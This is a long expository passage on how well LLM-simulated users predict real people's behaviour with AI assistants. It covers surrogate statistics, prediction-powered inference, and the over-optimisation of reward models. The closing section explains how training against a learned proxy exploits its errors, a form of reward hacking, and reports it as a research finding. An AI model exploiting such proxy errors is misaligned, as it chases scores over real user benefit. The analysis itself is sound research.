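Simulated non-buyers kept considering the offer where real non-buyers declined it, but they did not rush to purchase. For both groups, 4.3% of messages were in the deciding stage. If the five stages are numbered from 0 to 4, simulated messages were closer to buying than real ones by 0.40 of a stage for non-buyers and 0.09 for buyers. The table shows that the simulated user also overstated how many buyers were still considering the offer, although Chen concludes that it reproduces buyers almost exactly.

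The error was largest after a sales pitch, when 45.3% of real customers' messages were in the considering stage, compared with 75.2% of simulated customers' messages. After a neutral question, the figures were 3.5% and 4.7%. A company testing sales tactics on these simulated customers would therefore overrate the pitch.

Chen then told the simulated user that it could be uninterested, impatient or unresponsive. The error for non-buyers fell from +0.40 to +0.10 of a stage, but the error for buyers went from +0.09 to −0.19. The difference between the two groups' errors hardly changed. Chen takes this as evidence that prompting cannot fix the problem, since the simulated user still lacks information about which users should lose interest.

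Some difference between the groups would remain even with a perfect simulated user. Suppose that two customers have had identical conversations so far, but one has privately decided not to buy. That customer writes "Busy", and the other asks about the price. A perfect simulated user would have only the conversation to go on, so it would write each reply half the time. Its replies would show too much interest compared with those of the customer who leaves, and too little compared with those of the one who buys.

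About 28% of the service's customers bought. Weighting the errors for buyers and non-buyers by their real shares gives an average error of +0.02 of a stage after Chen's instruction, compared with +0.31 before it. The instruction therefore seems to have corrected the average level of interest, though the mix of reactions could still be wrong.

The evidence that the original simulated user overstated interest is stronger. Chen found the same pattern when DeepSeek-V4-Flash played the customer, and again when that model, rather than Claude, assigned the stages. But no person checked the stages, and the data come from one company. Every comparison starts from a message that a real customer sent, so the paper does not test whether simulated customers stop replying when real ones do, despite its title.

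### Outcomes of medical and customer-service conversations

Wrong decisions matter most when they change how the conversation ends. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured such outcomes with 1,298 people in the United Kingdom. Each participant read about everyday medical situations, such as a sudden severe headache. For each situation, they chose which of five levels of care the patient needed, from self-care to an ambulance, and named medical conditions that might be relevant. Doctors had agreed on the right answers beforehand.

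Bean and colleagues randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (a Cohere model that searches the internet) or whatever they would normally use at home. They later repeated the experiment with simulated patients, all played by GPT-4o. They told GPT-4o in its prompt that it had no medical knowledge and should use simple language, but did not train it on the participants' conversations. The table averages the three chatbots where possible and otherwise gives an upper limit that applies to all three.

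| | Right level of care | Named a relevant condition |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots alone | 56.3% | 94.9% |
| Simulated patients with chatbots | 57.3% | 60.7% |
| People with chatbots | below 44.2% | below 34.5% |

The simulated patients using the chatbots were much worse at naming conditions than the chatbots alone, but the drop was far smaller than with real people. They chose the level of care about as well as the chatbots alone, so testing with them showed almost nothing about how real patients would affect that result.

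In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the person's first message left out something the chatbot needed. The chatbots mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds to three-quarters of all conversations, but people often left it out of their final answer. GPT-4o probably recognises which symptoms and suggestions matter, even when its prompt says it has no medical knowledge.

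Using simulated patients instead of real users would also have reversed the finding on uplift. The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high for people without a chatbot as for people with one, so the chatbots made people worse at this. The published odds imply that the group without chatbots succeeded in at most about 48% of cases. The simulated patients succeeded in 60.7%, so a researcher who compared them with that group would have reported an uplift of at least 12 points.

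The simulated patients' results also did not show which situations people found difficult. Bean and colleagues ran ten simulated conversations for each combination of chatbot and situation. In 26 of the 30 combinations, the simulated patients chose the right level of care either every time or never, whereas people's answers varied. Where simulated accuracy was 10 points higher, people's accuracy was only 2 to 3 points higher on the level of care, and no higher on naming conditions. These estimates are imprecise because there were only ten situations per chatbot. A simulated user trained on people's final answers, like the one Chang and colleagues built, might do better, but Bean and colleagues did not test one.

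On τ-bench, the agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people. It did better with most of the general-purpose simulated users, up to 77.8%, but worse with all four fine-tuned ones. The Carnegie Mellon researchers attribute the lower scores to the fine-tuned models struggling to follow complex instructions. A lower success rate therefore does not by itself show that a simulated user is more realistic.

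The same data show how far wording and outcomes can diverge. The researchers grouped tasks by difficulty and averaged the gap between the agent's success rates with simulated users and with people, which they call the calibration error. In this selection from their results, the first two scores run from 0 to 100, where 100 means identical to people:

| Playing the customer | Communication style | Reactions to errors | Calibration error |
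|---|---|---|---|
| A different group of people | 87 | 94 | 8.1 points |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26 | 49 | 8.1 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 45 | 88 | 11.9 points |
| GPT-5.1 | 47 | 88 | 17.2 points |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote least like a customer but predicted success rates about as well as another group of people did. GPT-5.1 reacted to errors much more the way people do, but it predicted success rates much worse. A developer who chose a simulated user for its realistic messages could easily choose the worse predictor.

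Success here means passing τ-bench's automatic check, and people often disagreed with it. They judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check. They also judged a third of the conversations that passed to be unsuccessful or only partly successful, sometimes because the agent had correctly refused a request that the rules did not allow. Simulated users are not a good source for these judgements either. GPT-5.1's ratings of how human the agent seemed were higher than people's by 55% of the scale.

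### Errors for particular groups of users

An average can be accurate for a whole population but not for some of the people in it. Seshadri and colleagues tested this with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria, who used the same GPT-4o agent on 18 retail tasks from τ-bench. To select the tasks, the researchers ran GPT-4o as a simulated user five times on each candidate, then chose three tasks for each number of successes from zero to five. This set the average success rate with the simulated user at 50%.

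| Participants | Success rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| White speakers of Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 points |
| Black speakers of African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 points |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

The simulated user's average was almost exactly right for the first group and 10.6 points too high for the second. The success rate was only 33.4% among speakers of African American Vernacular English aged 55 and over, but this group had just 22 people. The difference between the two American groups remained after the researchers adjusted for age, education and experience with AI. Participants differed in both race and dialect, so the study cannot fully separate the effect of wording from other group differences. The differences between countries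 were not statistically significant.

The calibration errors come partly from how the researchers chose the tasks. An agent that really succeeds at a task 20% of the time has about a one-in-three chance of failing it five times in a row, and the task would then count as having a 0% success rate. Some of the hardest tasks were probably easier than they looked, which helps explain why people in the United States succeeded on 30.8% of them. But every group did tasks from the same set, so chance in the choice of tasks cannot easily explain why the error was so much larger for one dialect than for another.

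A developer who looked only at simulated conversations would also try to fix the wrong things. The researchers read 45 failed conversations of each kind and blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of failures with simulated users but only 24.5% of failures with people. The user was the main cause of 62.2% of the failures with people, often because they were ambiguous, misunderstood something or followed only part of the instructions. An agent that asked better questions might prevent many of these failures, but a developer testing with simulated users would seldom see the need for one.

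When Seshadri and colleagues told simulated users to be less polite, calibration improved for some of the groups with the largest errors. This suggests that a developer could adjust a simulated user for a particular group, but only with results from that group, which for many groups don't exist. The Hindustan Times article *When AI plays the customer* reports finding no published comparison of simulated and real users in any Indian language, although Indian companies are building agents for customers who may switch languages within a sentence.

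### Rankings of assistants

To test whether simulated users rank assistants correctly, researchers need results from people using several assistants. The τ-bench and sales studies each gave people only one. Bean and colleagues tested three chatbots, but people did similarly badly with all of them, so there was little ranking to reproduce.

For *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025) collected better data for this purpose. They had 107 people hold 909 conversations with nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and two small Phi-3 models from Microsoft. In 450 conversations the assistant tutored the person on a maths problem, and in 459 it helped write an email, a blog post or a piece of creative writing. People rated the interaction from 1 to 10. The researchers measured the outcome of tutoring by whether the person's final answer was right, and the outcome of writing by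 a second rating for the finished document.

Most of the simulated users were GPT-4o without any fine-tuning. The simplest versions received only the task and basic background. Others also received a profile that GPT-4o had extracted from a real person's conversation. The profile could include the maths concepts the person understood, their preferences for the document, their writing style, and how they interacted, such as whether they asked for clarification or gave feedback. A separate GPT-4o judge rated the assistant in each simulated conversation.

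The researchers averaged the ratings within 27 groups for each activity, one for every combination of assistant and difficulty level or document type. They then calculated the rank correlation between people's ratings and the judge's:

| Simulated user | Maths tutoring | Document writing |
|---|---|---|
| Without a profile | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| With the best profile for the task | 0.77 | 0.70 |

With Gemini 2.0 Flash as the simulated user, the correlation for document writing reached 0.74. Some of the remaining disagreement comes from the judge, whose ratings of the interaction in the real conversations correlated with people's at 0.83 for maths and 0.89 for documents. People also had different experiences with the same assistant. In 35% of the 34 pairs who had worked on the same maths problem with it, only one person reached the right answer.

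In maths tutoring, the best profile described only how the person interacted. It cut the average simulated message from about 90 words to 24, compared with 16 for people. In document writing, the full profile worked best. Describing only writing habits, such as grammar and punctuation, had little effect on the correlation in either activity. For ranking assistants, imitating people's writing style seems to matter less than imitating what they ask for and how they respond.

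These correlations are encouraging, given that a simulated conversation costs about ten cents and a real one costs five or six dollars. But they probably overstate how well simulated users would rank new assistants, because each profile came from the same real conversation that the simulated one was compared with. If someone pushed back repeatedly against a poor assistant, their profile would include that, and the simulated user might push back because of it. A new assistant has no real conversations from which to build profiles.

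A high correlation can also come from recognising the worst assistants. For document writing, people gave similar ratings to all the assistants except the two Phi-3 models. Suppose these two models took the lowest six places among the 27 groups. A simulated user that put them last but otherwise ordered the groups at random would have an expected rank correlation of about 0.52, close to the 0.55 achieved without profiles. The higher correlation with profiles, 0.70, suggests that the simulated user can separate the better assistants to some extent, but much less than that figure might imply.

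Dou and colleagues then ranked 18 assistants using a fixed set of profiles. Simulated students solved 84% of maths problems with Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft, but 48% with Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had its extended reasoning set to the minimum. The result may be correct, but no real students used these two assistants in the study.

Developers must at least use the same simulated user for every assistant they compare. When Seshadri and colleagues changed only the model playing the customer, the same agent's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. A difference this large between two companies' agents could come entirely from the companies' choice of simulated user. Testing with several simulated users can expose this problem, but they may all share the same errors.

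The Carnegie Mellon researchers recommend testing agents broadly with simulated users, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. This works well for assistants that differ greatly. For close competitors, the check can cost as much as a full user study, because detecting a small difference takes just as many people. In that case, simulated users save money only if the developer can also trust them for later versions that people have not tested.

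## When predictions can replace human measurements

Medical researchers often cannot wait years to find out whether a cancer drug prolongs life, so they measure something that changes sooner, such as the size of the tumour. Statisticians call such a measurement a surrogate and have worked out the conditions under which researchers can infer a treatment's effect on the outcome from its effect on the surrogate. The same conditions apply when the surrogate is a model's prediction of how people would perform.

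### Surrogacy and comparability

Suppose that a developer has an old and a new design of an assistant and wants to know how the new one changes people's accuracy. The problem involves four quantities:

- W is the design: 0 for the old one, 1 for the new one.
- X is what the developer knows about the user and the task beforehand, such as the subject of a question.
- S is the prediction, such as the share of simulated conversations that end in the right answer.
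- Y is the human outcome, such as whether a person's final answer is right.

If chance decides who gets which design, the effect of the new design is

τ = E[Y | W = 1] − E[Y | W = 0]

where E stands for an average. The developer can produce S for both designs but wants to avoid measuring Y.

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, set out conditions that make this possible for policies such as job training, whose effects take years to appear. Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing*, adapted the conditions to outcomes generated by a language model. The first condition is surrogacy:

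Y ⊥ W | S, X

The symbol ⊥ means "is independent of". Among cases with the same prediction and the same background, the human outcome must not depend on the design. For example, if a simulated user scores 70% on one maths question with the old assistant and 70% on another with the new one, people must do equally well on both, on average.

The second condition is comparability:

Y ⊥ P | S, X

Here P records whether a case belongs to the calibration data or to the new experiment. A prediction of 70%, for example, must correspond to the same human results in both. The calibration data must also cover the predictions in the new experiment. If they contain no prediction above 80%, we don't know what human results to expect when the model predicts 95%.

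The developer uses the calibration data to estimate the average human outcome for each prediction and background:

μ(s, x) = E[Y | S = s, X = x]

This is an ordinary regression problem. The effect then follows in three steps:

1. The average outcome with design w is the average of E[Y | S, X, W = w] over the values of S and X that occur with that design.
2. Under surrogacy, the design makes no difference once S and X are known, so E[Y | S, X, W = w] equals E[Y | S, X].
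3. Under comparability, E[Y | S, X] equals the function μ from the calibration data.

The result is

τ = E[μ(S, X) | W = 1] − E[μ(S, X) | W = 0]

and the developer can calculate the right-hand side without new participants.

The predictions don't have to equal the human results. Suppose μ = 0.2 + 0.5 × S, so people get 60% right where the simulated user gets 80%. If the new design raises the average prediction from 60% to 80%, the calibrated gain is 10 points instead of 20. Calibration can correct a simulated user that is consistently too successful, as long as the same correction is right for both designs.

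### The surrogate paradox

A high correlation between S and Y does not guarantee that. Suppose that a simulated user predicts, for each question, whether a person will get it right:

| | Old assistant | New assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Share of questions predicted right | 50% | 60% |
| People's accuracy on those questions | 95% | 80% |
| People's accuracy on the other questions | 25% | 10% |
| People's overall accuracy | 60% | 52% |

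The predictions correlate with people's answers at 0.71 for the old assistant and 0.69 for the new one, which is very good for single answers. A developer who calibrated on the old assistant would predict an accuracy of 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 25% = 67% for the new one, a gain of 7 points, but people's accuracy falls by 8 points. This could happen if the new assistant writes longer explanations, because the simulated user reads every word and finds the right answer more often, while people skim and miss it.

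Statisticians call such a reversal the surrogate paradox. It would still occur here if the developer pooled human results for both assistants to estimate μ. In the pooled results, people correctly answer 87% of the questions they were predicted to get right and 18% of the others, so the calibrated effect is still a gain of 7 points. This estimate is wrong because surrogacy fails, since people do 15 points worse with the new assistant when the prediction is the same.

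*Meta-Analysis of High-Dimensional Surrogate Markers* (2026) gives three conditions that rule out the paradox. Higher predictions must go with better human outcomes. The new design must not shift predictions downwards anywhere in their range. At any prediction, people must do at least as well with the new design as with the old. The example meets the first two conditions but not the third, which is the hardest to check because it depends on how people perform with the new design. When all three hold, they guarantee the direction of the effect, but its predicted size can still be wrong.

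Surrogacy can fail even if the new design affects people only through what the prediction captures. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) attributes this to hidden causes that influence both the surrogate and the outcome. Suppose some questions are harder for both simulated and real users, but X does not include difficulty. If a new assistant raises the prediction on every question, a question predicted at 70% with the new assistant is on average harder than one predicted at 70% with the old one, so people may do worse on it. Including more information about each task in X reduces this problem.

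### Spotify's test on headlines

Spotify wanted to know whether language models could replace users in its product experiments. Persson, Schultzberg and Ankargren, who work there, tested this on experiments from the website Upworthy that already had human results. Between January 2013 and April 2015, Upworthy showed visitors randomly chosen headlines for the same article and counted the clicks. The researchers selected 417 of these experiments in which one headline was a question and the other was not.

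They asked gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to predict what share of typical readers would click on each headline, and averaged ten replies. They then calibrated these predictions against human click rates from other experiments in the set, using three methods. One fitted a straight line. The other two, random forests and gradient-boosted trees, combine many decision trees and can fit curved relationships.

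| Source of the estimate | Effect of a question on the click rate, in percentage points | Share of the human effect | Gap from the human effect, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | −0.116 | 100% | – |
| Raw predictions | −0.045 | 39% | 2.7 |
| Linear calibration | −0.056 | 48% | 2.3 |
| Random forest | −0.079 | 68% | 1.2 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | −0.072 | 62% | 1.4 |

The raw predictions had the right sign but were much too small. Both tree-based estimates were within sampling error of the human effect, and Persson and colleagues conclude that these methods close the gap. That conclusion is generous, because the estimates still miss about a third of the effect and the sampling error is large. Given the random forest's gap and its standard error, the method could be overstating the effect by a fifth or missing more than four-fifths of it. The background variables also included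 headline length, which is part of a headline's design, so some of the recovered effect may come from length instead of the language model's predictions.

Spotify's *When Can LLMs Replace Humans in A/B Tests?*, a summary for a wider audience, reports that linear calibration landed 3.8 standard errors from the human benchmark. This is the error in the average click rate, whereas the 2.3 in the table is the error in the effect of a question. The 3.8 comes from a separate check, in which Persson and colleagues fitted each method to the first 80% of the experiments by date and predicted click rates in the last 20%. Actual click rates were 0.20 percentage points, or 3.8 standard errors, higher than the linear method predicted. The tree-based methods were off by 1.6 and 1.4 standard errors.

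Failing this check matters less than it seems, because errors shared by both kinds of headline cancel. Passing it is also weak evidence of surrogacy. In the surrogate paradox example, the pooled calibration is 7 points too low for the old assistant and 7 points too high for the new one, so the average error is zero even though the predicted effect has the wrong sign. Persson and colleagues' theoretical version of the test avoids this problem by checking each design separately.

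They also show why averaging several replies helps. A language model's replies to the same prompt vary, and a regression on noisy predictions underestimates how strongly human outcomes follow them. In a linear model, the calibrated effect shrinks by the factor

R = V / (V + σ²/K)

where V is the variance of the model's average predictions for cases with the same background, σ² is the variance between replies to one prompt, and K is the number of replies averaged. If V and σ² are equal, a single reply recovers half the effect and ten replies recover 91%. The same applies to repeated conversations with a simulated user. Persson and colleagues also link the 39% to this noise, but noise that averages to zero does not change the expected difference between two sets of raw predictions. More probably, gpt-4o-mini predicted too small a difference.

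### Why headlines are an easy case

Spotify regards headlines as a nearly ideal case for language models. The outcome is a single click, every design is a short text, and the models' training data includes a great deal about what makes people click. Upworthy had also run thousands of experiments of the same kind, so the calibration data contained many comparisons like those being predicted. The researchers found little sign that gpt-4o-mini had memorised the headlines. When they gave it the first four words of 300 headlines, it never came close to completing one correctly.

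An AI assistant is harder to represent because its effect depends on a whole conversation rather than one short text. Calibration data are also scarcer. *ChatBench* covers only two chatbots.

A correction learned from headlines would not carry over to other subjects. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reviews comparisons between language models and people in social science experiments, where the models usually exaggerated effects. In the largest comparison, of 156 studies, models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects. But they also produced significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none, depending on the model. A company that used such a model to choose between designs would often see improvements that do not exist.

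### Designs that nobody has tested

To check surrogacy for a new design, researchers need data on S, W and Y together, so people must use the design. Athey and colleagues show that surrogacy has no testable implications without such data. Researchers can use results from earlier designs to show that a predictor fails, but not to confirm that it will work for the next design.

Persson and colleagues showed this with simulated data, where they knew the true effects. They calibrated the predictions on two old designs and then added a third, which affected people partly in a way that the predictions did not capture. The calibrated estimate of the difference between the old designs was 0.42, when the true effect was 0.30. The estimate for the new design was 0.58, when the true effect was 0.72. Scaling the predictions down to correct the first error would have made the second one worse.

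The risk of relying on a prediction depends on how different the new design is. Predictions are safer for a design that only shortens replies by a tenth than for one that starts asking for missing details, but there is less to learn from them. Persson and colleagues expect surrogacy to be more plausible if the predictor's training data include people's responses to several designs and record which design each person used. Usage logs from a single design show how people behave with that design, but not how a change would affect them.

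Athey and colleagues propose building a library of surrogates that have worked in several past experiments. Their example is a Californian job-training programme with nine years of results from four places. They set aside Riverside's long-term results and predicted the programme's long-term effects there from the first six quarters of employment, earnings and welfare records, using the relation between short-term and long-term outcomes in the other three places. The predictions were close to the real effects, and the standard error for the average employment rate was 35% smaller than with the long-term data alone. Six quarters of data might therefore be enough to evaluate the next programme of this kind.

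A similar library for AI assistants would contain predicted and measured effects from many user studies. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) proposes learning directly from such pairs of effects, with one data point per experiment. A predictor that is wrong about individual people could then still be useful, as long as its predicted effects tracked the real ones across experiments. This approach relaxes surrogacy and comparability. But it needs at least as many past experiments as there are short-term measures, and usually far more, so it suits a company that runs hundreds of online tests better than a laboratory that runs two user studies a year.

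A library would also need regular updating. As Spotify points out, providers replace their language models, and a calibration fitted to one model may be wrong for its successor. People also change how they use assistants.

### Correcting predictions with a few participants

A developer can avoid relying on surrogacy and comparability by having some people use the new assistant and measuring how wrong the predictions are for it. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed a general method for this, based on an older technique for correcting surveys. The estimate of the average human outcome is

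(average prediction over all N cases) + (average of Y − S over the n measured cases)

Suppose a simulated user answers 5,000 questions with the new assistant and gets 82% right. The researchers draw 200 similar questions at random and have people answer them with the assistant. The people get 66% right, while the simulated user gets 80% on the same 200. The simulated user overestimates people's score by 14 points on this sample, so the corrected estimate for people is 82 − 14 = 68%. This is 2 points higher than the people's measured score because the simulated user scored 2 points lower on the 200 questions than on the 5,000, which suggests that the random sample was slightly harder than average.

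The simulated user's bias cancels, however large it is. On average, the first part of the formula equals E[S] and the second equals E[Y] − E[S], so their sum equals E[Y]. If the simulated user scored 10 points higher on every question, the first part would rise by 10 points and the second would fall by 10.

The measured cases can be used to estimate prediction errors on the rest only if they are a random sample from the same population. The estimate could be wrong if participants held back some tasks, as developers in METR's study did, because the prediction errors on those tasks might be different. The predictor also must not be trained on the measured answers, because its errors would then look too small. Researchers can avoid this by splitting the human data and using each part to check a predictor trained on the rest.

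To compare two new designs, researchers need some participants for each, because the average error may differ between them.

### How many participants the predictions are worth

The 95% confidence interval for the estimate is

estimate ± 1.96 × √(variance of (Y − S) / n + variance of S / N)

With many predictions, the second term is close to zero, and the estimate's precision depends on how much the prediction errors vary. A poor predictor can make the estimate less precise than one based on the human results alone. If S and Y have equal variance and their correlation is 0.4, the variance of Y − S is 1.2 times that of Y, so 200 measured cases combined with predictions give about the same precision as 167 measured cases without them.

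A later version of the method solves this by multiplying both averages of S by a weight λ, which researchers choose to minimise the variance. Useless predictions get a weight of zero. Chen, Guo and Li (2026), in *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference*, derive the resulting variance:

variance = (variance of Y / n) × (1 − ρ² × N / (n + N))

where ρ is the correlation between S and Y. With unlimited predictions, N / (n + N) approaches 1, and the measured cases are worth

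effective sample = n / (1 − ρ²)

| Correlation (ρ) | 200 measured cases with unlimited predictions | 200 measured cases with 2,000 predictions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 238 | 234 |
| 0.63 | 332 | 313 |
| 0.9 | about 1,050 | about 760 |

The gain is small until the correlation is high, because the correlation enters as a square.

Researchers must measure ρ on the unit that they sample, or they will overestimate the gain. When the assistant was GPT-4o, the fine-tuned simulated user in *ChatBench* reached a correlation of 0.63, calculated from the average accuracy on each question. If researchers randomly draw 200 questions and have about nine people answer each, a correlation of 0.63 makes those questions as informative as 332 would be without predictions. If they collect only one answer per question, they need the correlation with single answers, which is lower because chance affects single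 answers more than averages.

Suppose people get 70% right on average and their true accuracy varies between questions with a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. A correlation of 0.63 with averages of nine answers then corresponds to about 0.39 with single answers, and 200 answers combined with predictions give about the same precision as 235 answers alone. Even a perfect prediction of every question's accuracy would correlate with single answers at only 0.55, because some people get a question right and others get it wrong. If every participant answers the same fixed questions and the prediction depends only on the question, the predictions add no precision because they can't distinguish between participants who do better and worse.

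Such predictions only modestly reduce the number of people a user study needs. If each person answers one randomly drawn question, detecting a rise in accuracy from 70% to 75% takes about 1,250 people per arm. Under the same assumptions, predictions as good as *ChatBench*'s would reduce that to about 1,050, and knowing each question's accuracy exactly would reduce it to about 850.

When the aim is to compare two assistants, the correlation within each assistant's group matters, as Chen, Guo and Li show. Pooling results from a strong and a weak assistant can produce a high correlation simply because the predictor gives the stronger one higher scores. If the same people or questions appear with both assistants, the relevant correlation is between predicted and actual differences, which can be much higher or lower than the correlation for either assistant alone. In *ChatBench*, a chatbot's own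 accuracy correlated at only about 0.27 with how much people improved on a question. Adding predictions with that correlation to 200 measured improvements would give about the same precision as measuring 215.

### Mixed-subjects designs

*The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025) applies prediction-powered inference to planning social science experiments. Before the study, researchers estimate ρ from a pilot or earlier data, then work out how many human participants and how many language model predictions give the most precise result for their budget. The human answers remain the standard, and the model's answers count only to the extent that they help predict the human answers.

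The gains so far are modest. According to Hullman and colleagues, Broska's team combined 10,000 human decisions about moral dilemmas with 100,000 predicted ones, which raised the effective sample to at most 11,275. By the formula above, that implies a correlation of about 0.35. Another team used 100 human responses to each of two large social surveys and gained the equivalent of up to 14 more respondents. Hullman and colleagues attribute these results partly to the models' errors and partly to people often giving different answers when asked the same question twice, a limit that a better model would not remove.

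They also ask whether the method is worth the trouble, because reliably estimating the predictor's error takes a fair number of human answers, which may be enough to answer the research question without the predictor. The method is more useful where each measurement is expensive, as in health research.

Using models in place of human measurements may also work better for grading than for predicting behaviour, because models tend to be more accurate when they judge a text or an image. In a study of writing assistants, participants could write essays, some with help and some without. A language model could then grade every essay, and experts could grade a random sample from each group. This would save the experts' time, but not the participants'.

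A developer can also use predictions to choose which designs to test on people, as with SimEvals, and Spotify recommends this as a safer use than replacing the users. To decide whether the chosen design needs a human pilot, Persson and colleagues weigh the cost of the pilot against the expected cost of a wrong decision:

expected loss = n × c + M × ℓ × (probability of a wrong decision)

Here n is the number of people in the pilot, c the cost per person, M the number of eventual users, and ℓ the loss per user if the decision is wrong. A pilot with 200 people at $5 each costs $1,000. If an inferior assistant would cost a million users one cent each, the pilot pays for itself when it lowers the probability of a wrong decision by more than 10 percentage points. A reduction that large is plausible for an assistant that works differently from its predecessors, but much less plausible for one that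 only gives slightly shorter replies.

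## Training an assistant against a model of its user

A predictor good enough to compare two given designs can still be a poor target for training, because training in effect searches through many designs for the one with the highest score.

### Why the predictor overrates the winner

Suppose a developer has 100 designs whose true values have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A predictor gives each design a score equal to its true value plus an independent, normally distributed error with the same standard deviation. The correlation between the scores and the true values is 0.71. If two designs are picked at random, the better one has the higher score 75% of the time.

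The developer now picks the design with the highest score. The scores have a standard deviation of √2, or 1.41, and the highest of 100 normal values is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. The winner therefore scores about 3.5, but it is worth only about 1.8. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general formula, which for averages of zero is

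expected true value = score × V / (V + σ²)

where V is the variance of the true values and σ² the variance of the errors. Here the two are equal, so on average half of any score is error.

| Designs searched | Winner's score | Winner's true value | Value of the best design |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 10,000 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 3.9 |

The search is still worthwhile, because a design picked at random is worth 0. A longer search finds a better design, although it also widens the gap between the winner's score and its value. A developer who knows the two variances can correct for this gap by halving the score.

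This changes if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that very large errors are more common than in a normal distribution. Suppose the predictor also mistakenly adds 10 points to the scores of one design in a hundred, at random. With 10 designs, the winner's true value averages about 1.0. It falls to 0.8 with 100 designs and 0.6 with 200, because a longer search is more likely to find an overrated design and choose it regardless of its true value.

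In this simple case, a search through many thousands of designs would find many overrated ones and pick a fairly good one among them. But if the errors follow a power law, larger searches keep finding larger errors. A score of 20 then almost certainly comes from an error of about 20, because a true value that far above average is practically impossible. As the search grows, the expected true value of the chosen design falls back towards that of a design picked at random.

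A learned model of users can easily misjudge designs unlike its training data. For instance, it might accept any reply that ends with a neat list of next steps, because such replies were usually good in the recorded conversations. Training an assistant against the model can find this weakness faster than random sampling would, since each change builds on the last one that raised the score. Training also moves the assistant away from the designs on which the developer calibrated the model, so comparability is likely to fail for the designs that score highest.

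### Over-optimisation curves

Gao and colleagues measured how far a search can go before the true outcome falls. They studied reward models, networks trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so a reward model with six billion parameters supplied the "gold" score instead. They used its labels for 90,000 pairs of answers to train smaller reward models, the proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model from the GPT-3 series against each proxy and tracked the gold score.

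One way of optimising was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n answers and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. The other was reinforcement learning. To measure how far each had moved the model's answers from the original ones, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two distributions of answers are identical. For best-of-n sampling it is log n − (n − 1)/n. With d as the square root of the divergence, the gold score followed these curves:

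best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the proxy. The first term is the gain from optimising, and the second is a loss that grows faster than the gain. If α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, best-of-n sampling raises the gold score by 0.90 with 10 answers and by 1.25 with about 1,400, but by only 1.16 with 60,000. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data with up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

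The proxy score kept rising while the gold score fell. As Gao and colleagues point out, independent normal errors cannot produce such a fall, so the proxies' errors must have been of some other kind. Larger proxies and more training data delayed the fall and raised the peak, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were hardly better than chance. A penalty on the KL divergence only made the training stop earlier, without improving the gold score at any given divergence.

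The models in these experiments are now outdated, but later work has found curves of the same shape. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train on preferences directly, without a separate reward model. Correcting for the length of the answers, an obvious thing for a model to exploit, did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

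Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, asked how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. In their simplified model, each possible answer has an independent, normally distributed value, as in the example of the 100 designs. They prove that the expected gain cannot exceed

σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the standard deviation of the values, K the limit on KL divergence, M the number of comparisons and p the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given request. Once K is larger than the logarithm, further optimisation cannot raise this ceiling, and it risks exploiting the proxy's errors. More data raises the ceiling only slowly. If p is 1, going from 10,000 to a million comparisons raises it from 4.5σ to 5.4σ.

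Aouad and colleagues tested the square-root-of-logarithm rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The rule accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the results, but models again supplied the preferences. Nobody has published such a curve for people's accuracy or working time with an assistant, which would require testing people with the assistant at many stages of its training.

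### Asking people again after each round

In the experiments on screen layouts and on displayed confidence, Duan's and Vodrahalli's teams each fitted a model of people once and then optimised against it. Hilgard, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Representations by Humans, for Humans*, instead went back to people repeatedly. Their aim was to find displays of data from which people make good decisions, and their procedure repeats three steps:

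1. Show people the current displays and record their decisions.
2. Train a neural network, the human model, to predict those decisions from the displays.
3. Keep the human model fixed, and use gradient descent to change the displays so that its predicted decisions are more often right.

The third step requires a human model because nobody can calculate a slope through a person's head. The slope of the loss with respect to the display settings is a product of three factors:

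(change in loss per change in decision) × (change in decision per change in display) × (change in display per change in settings)

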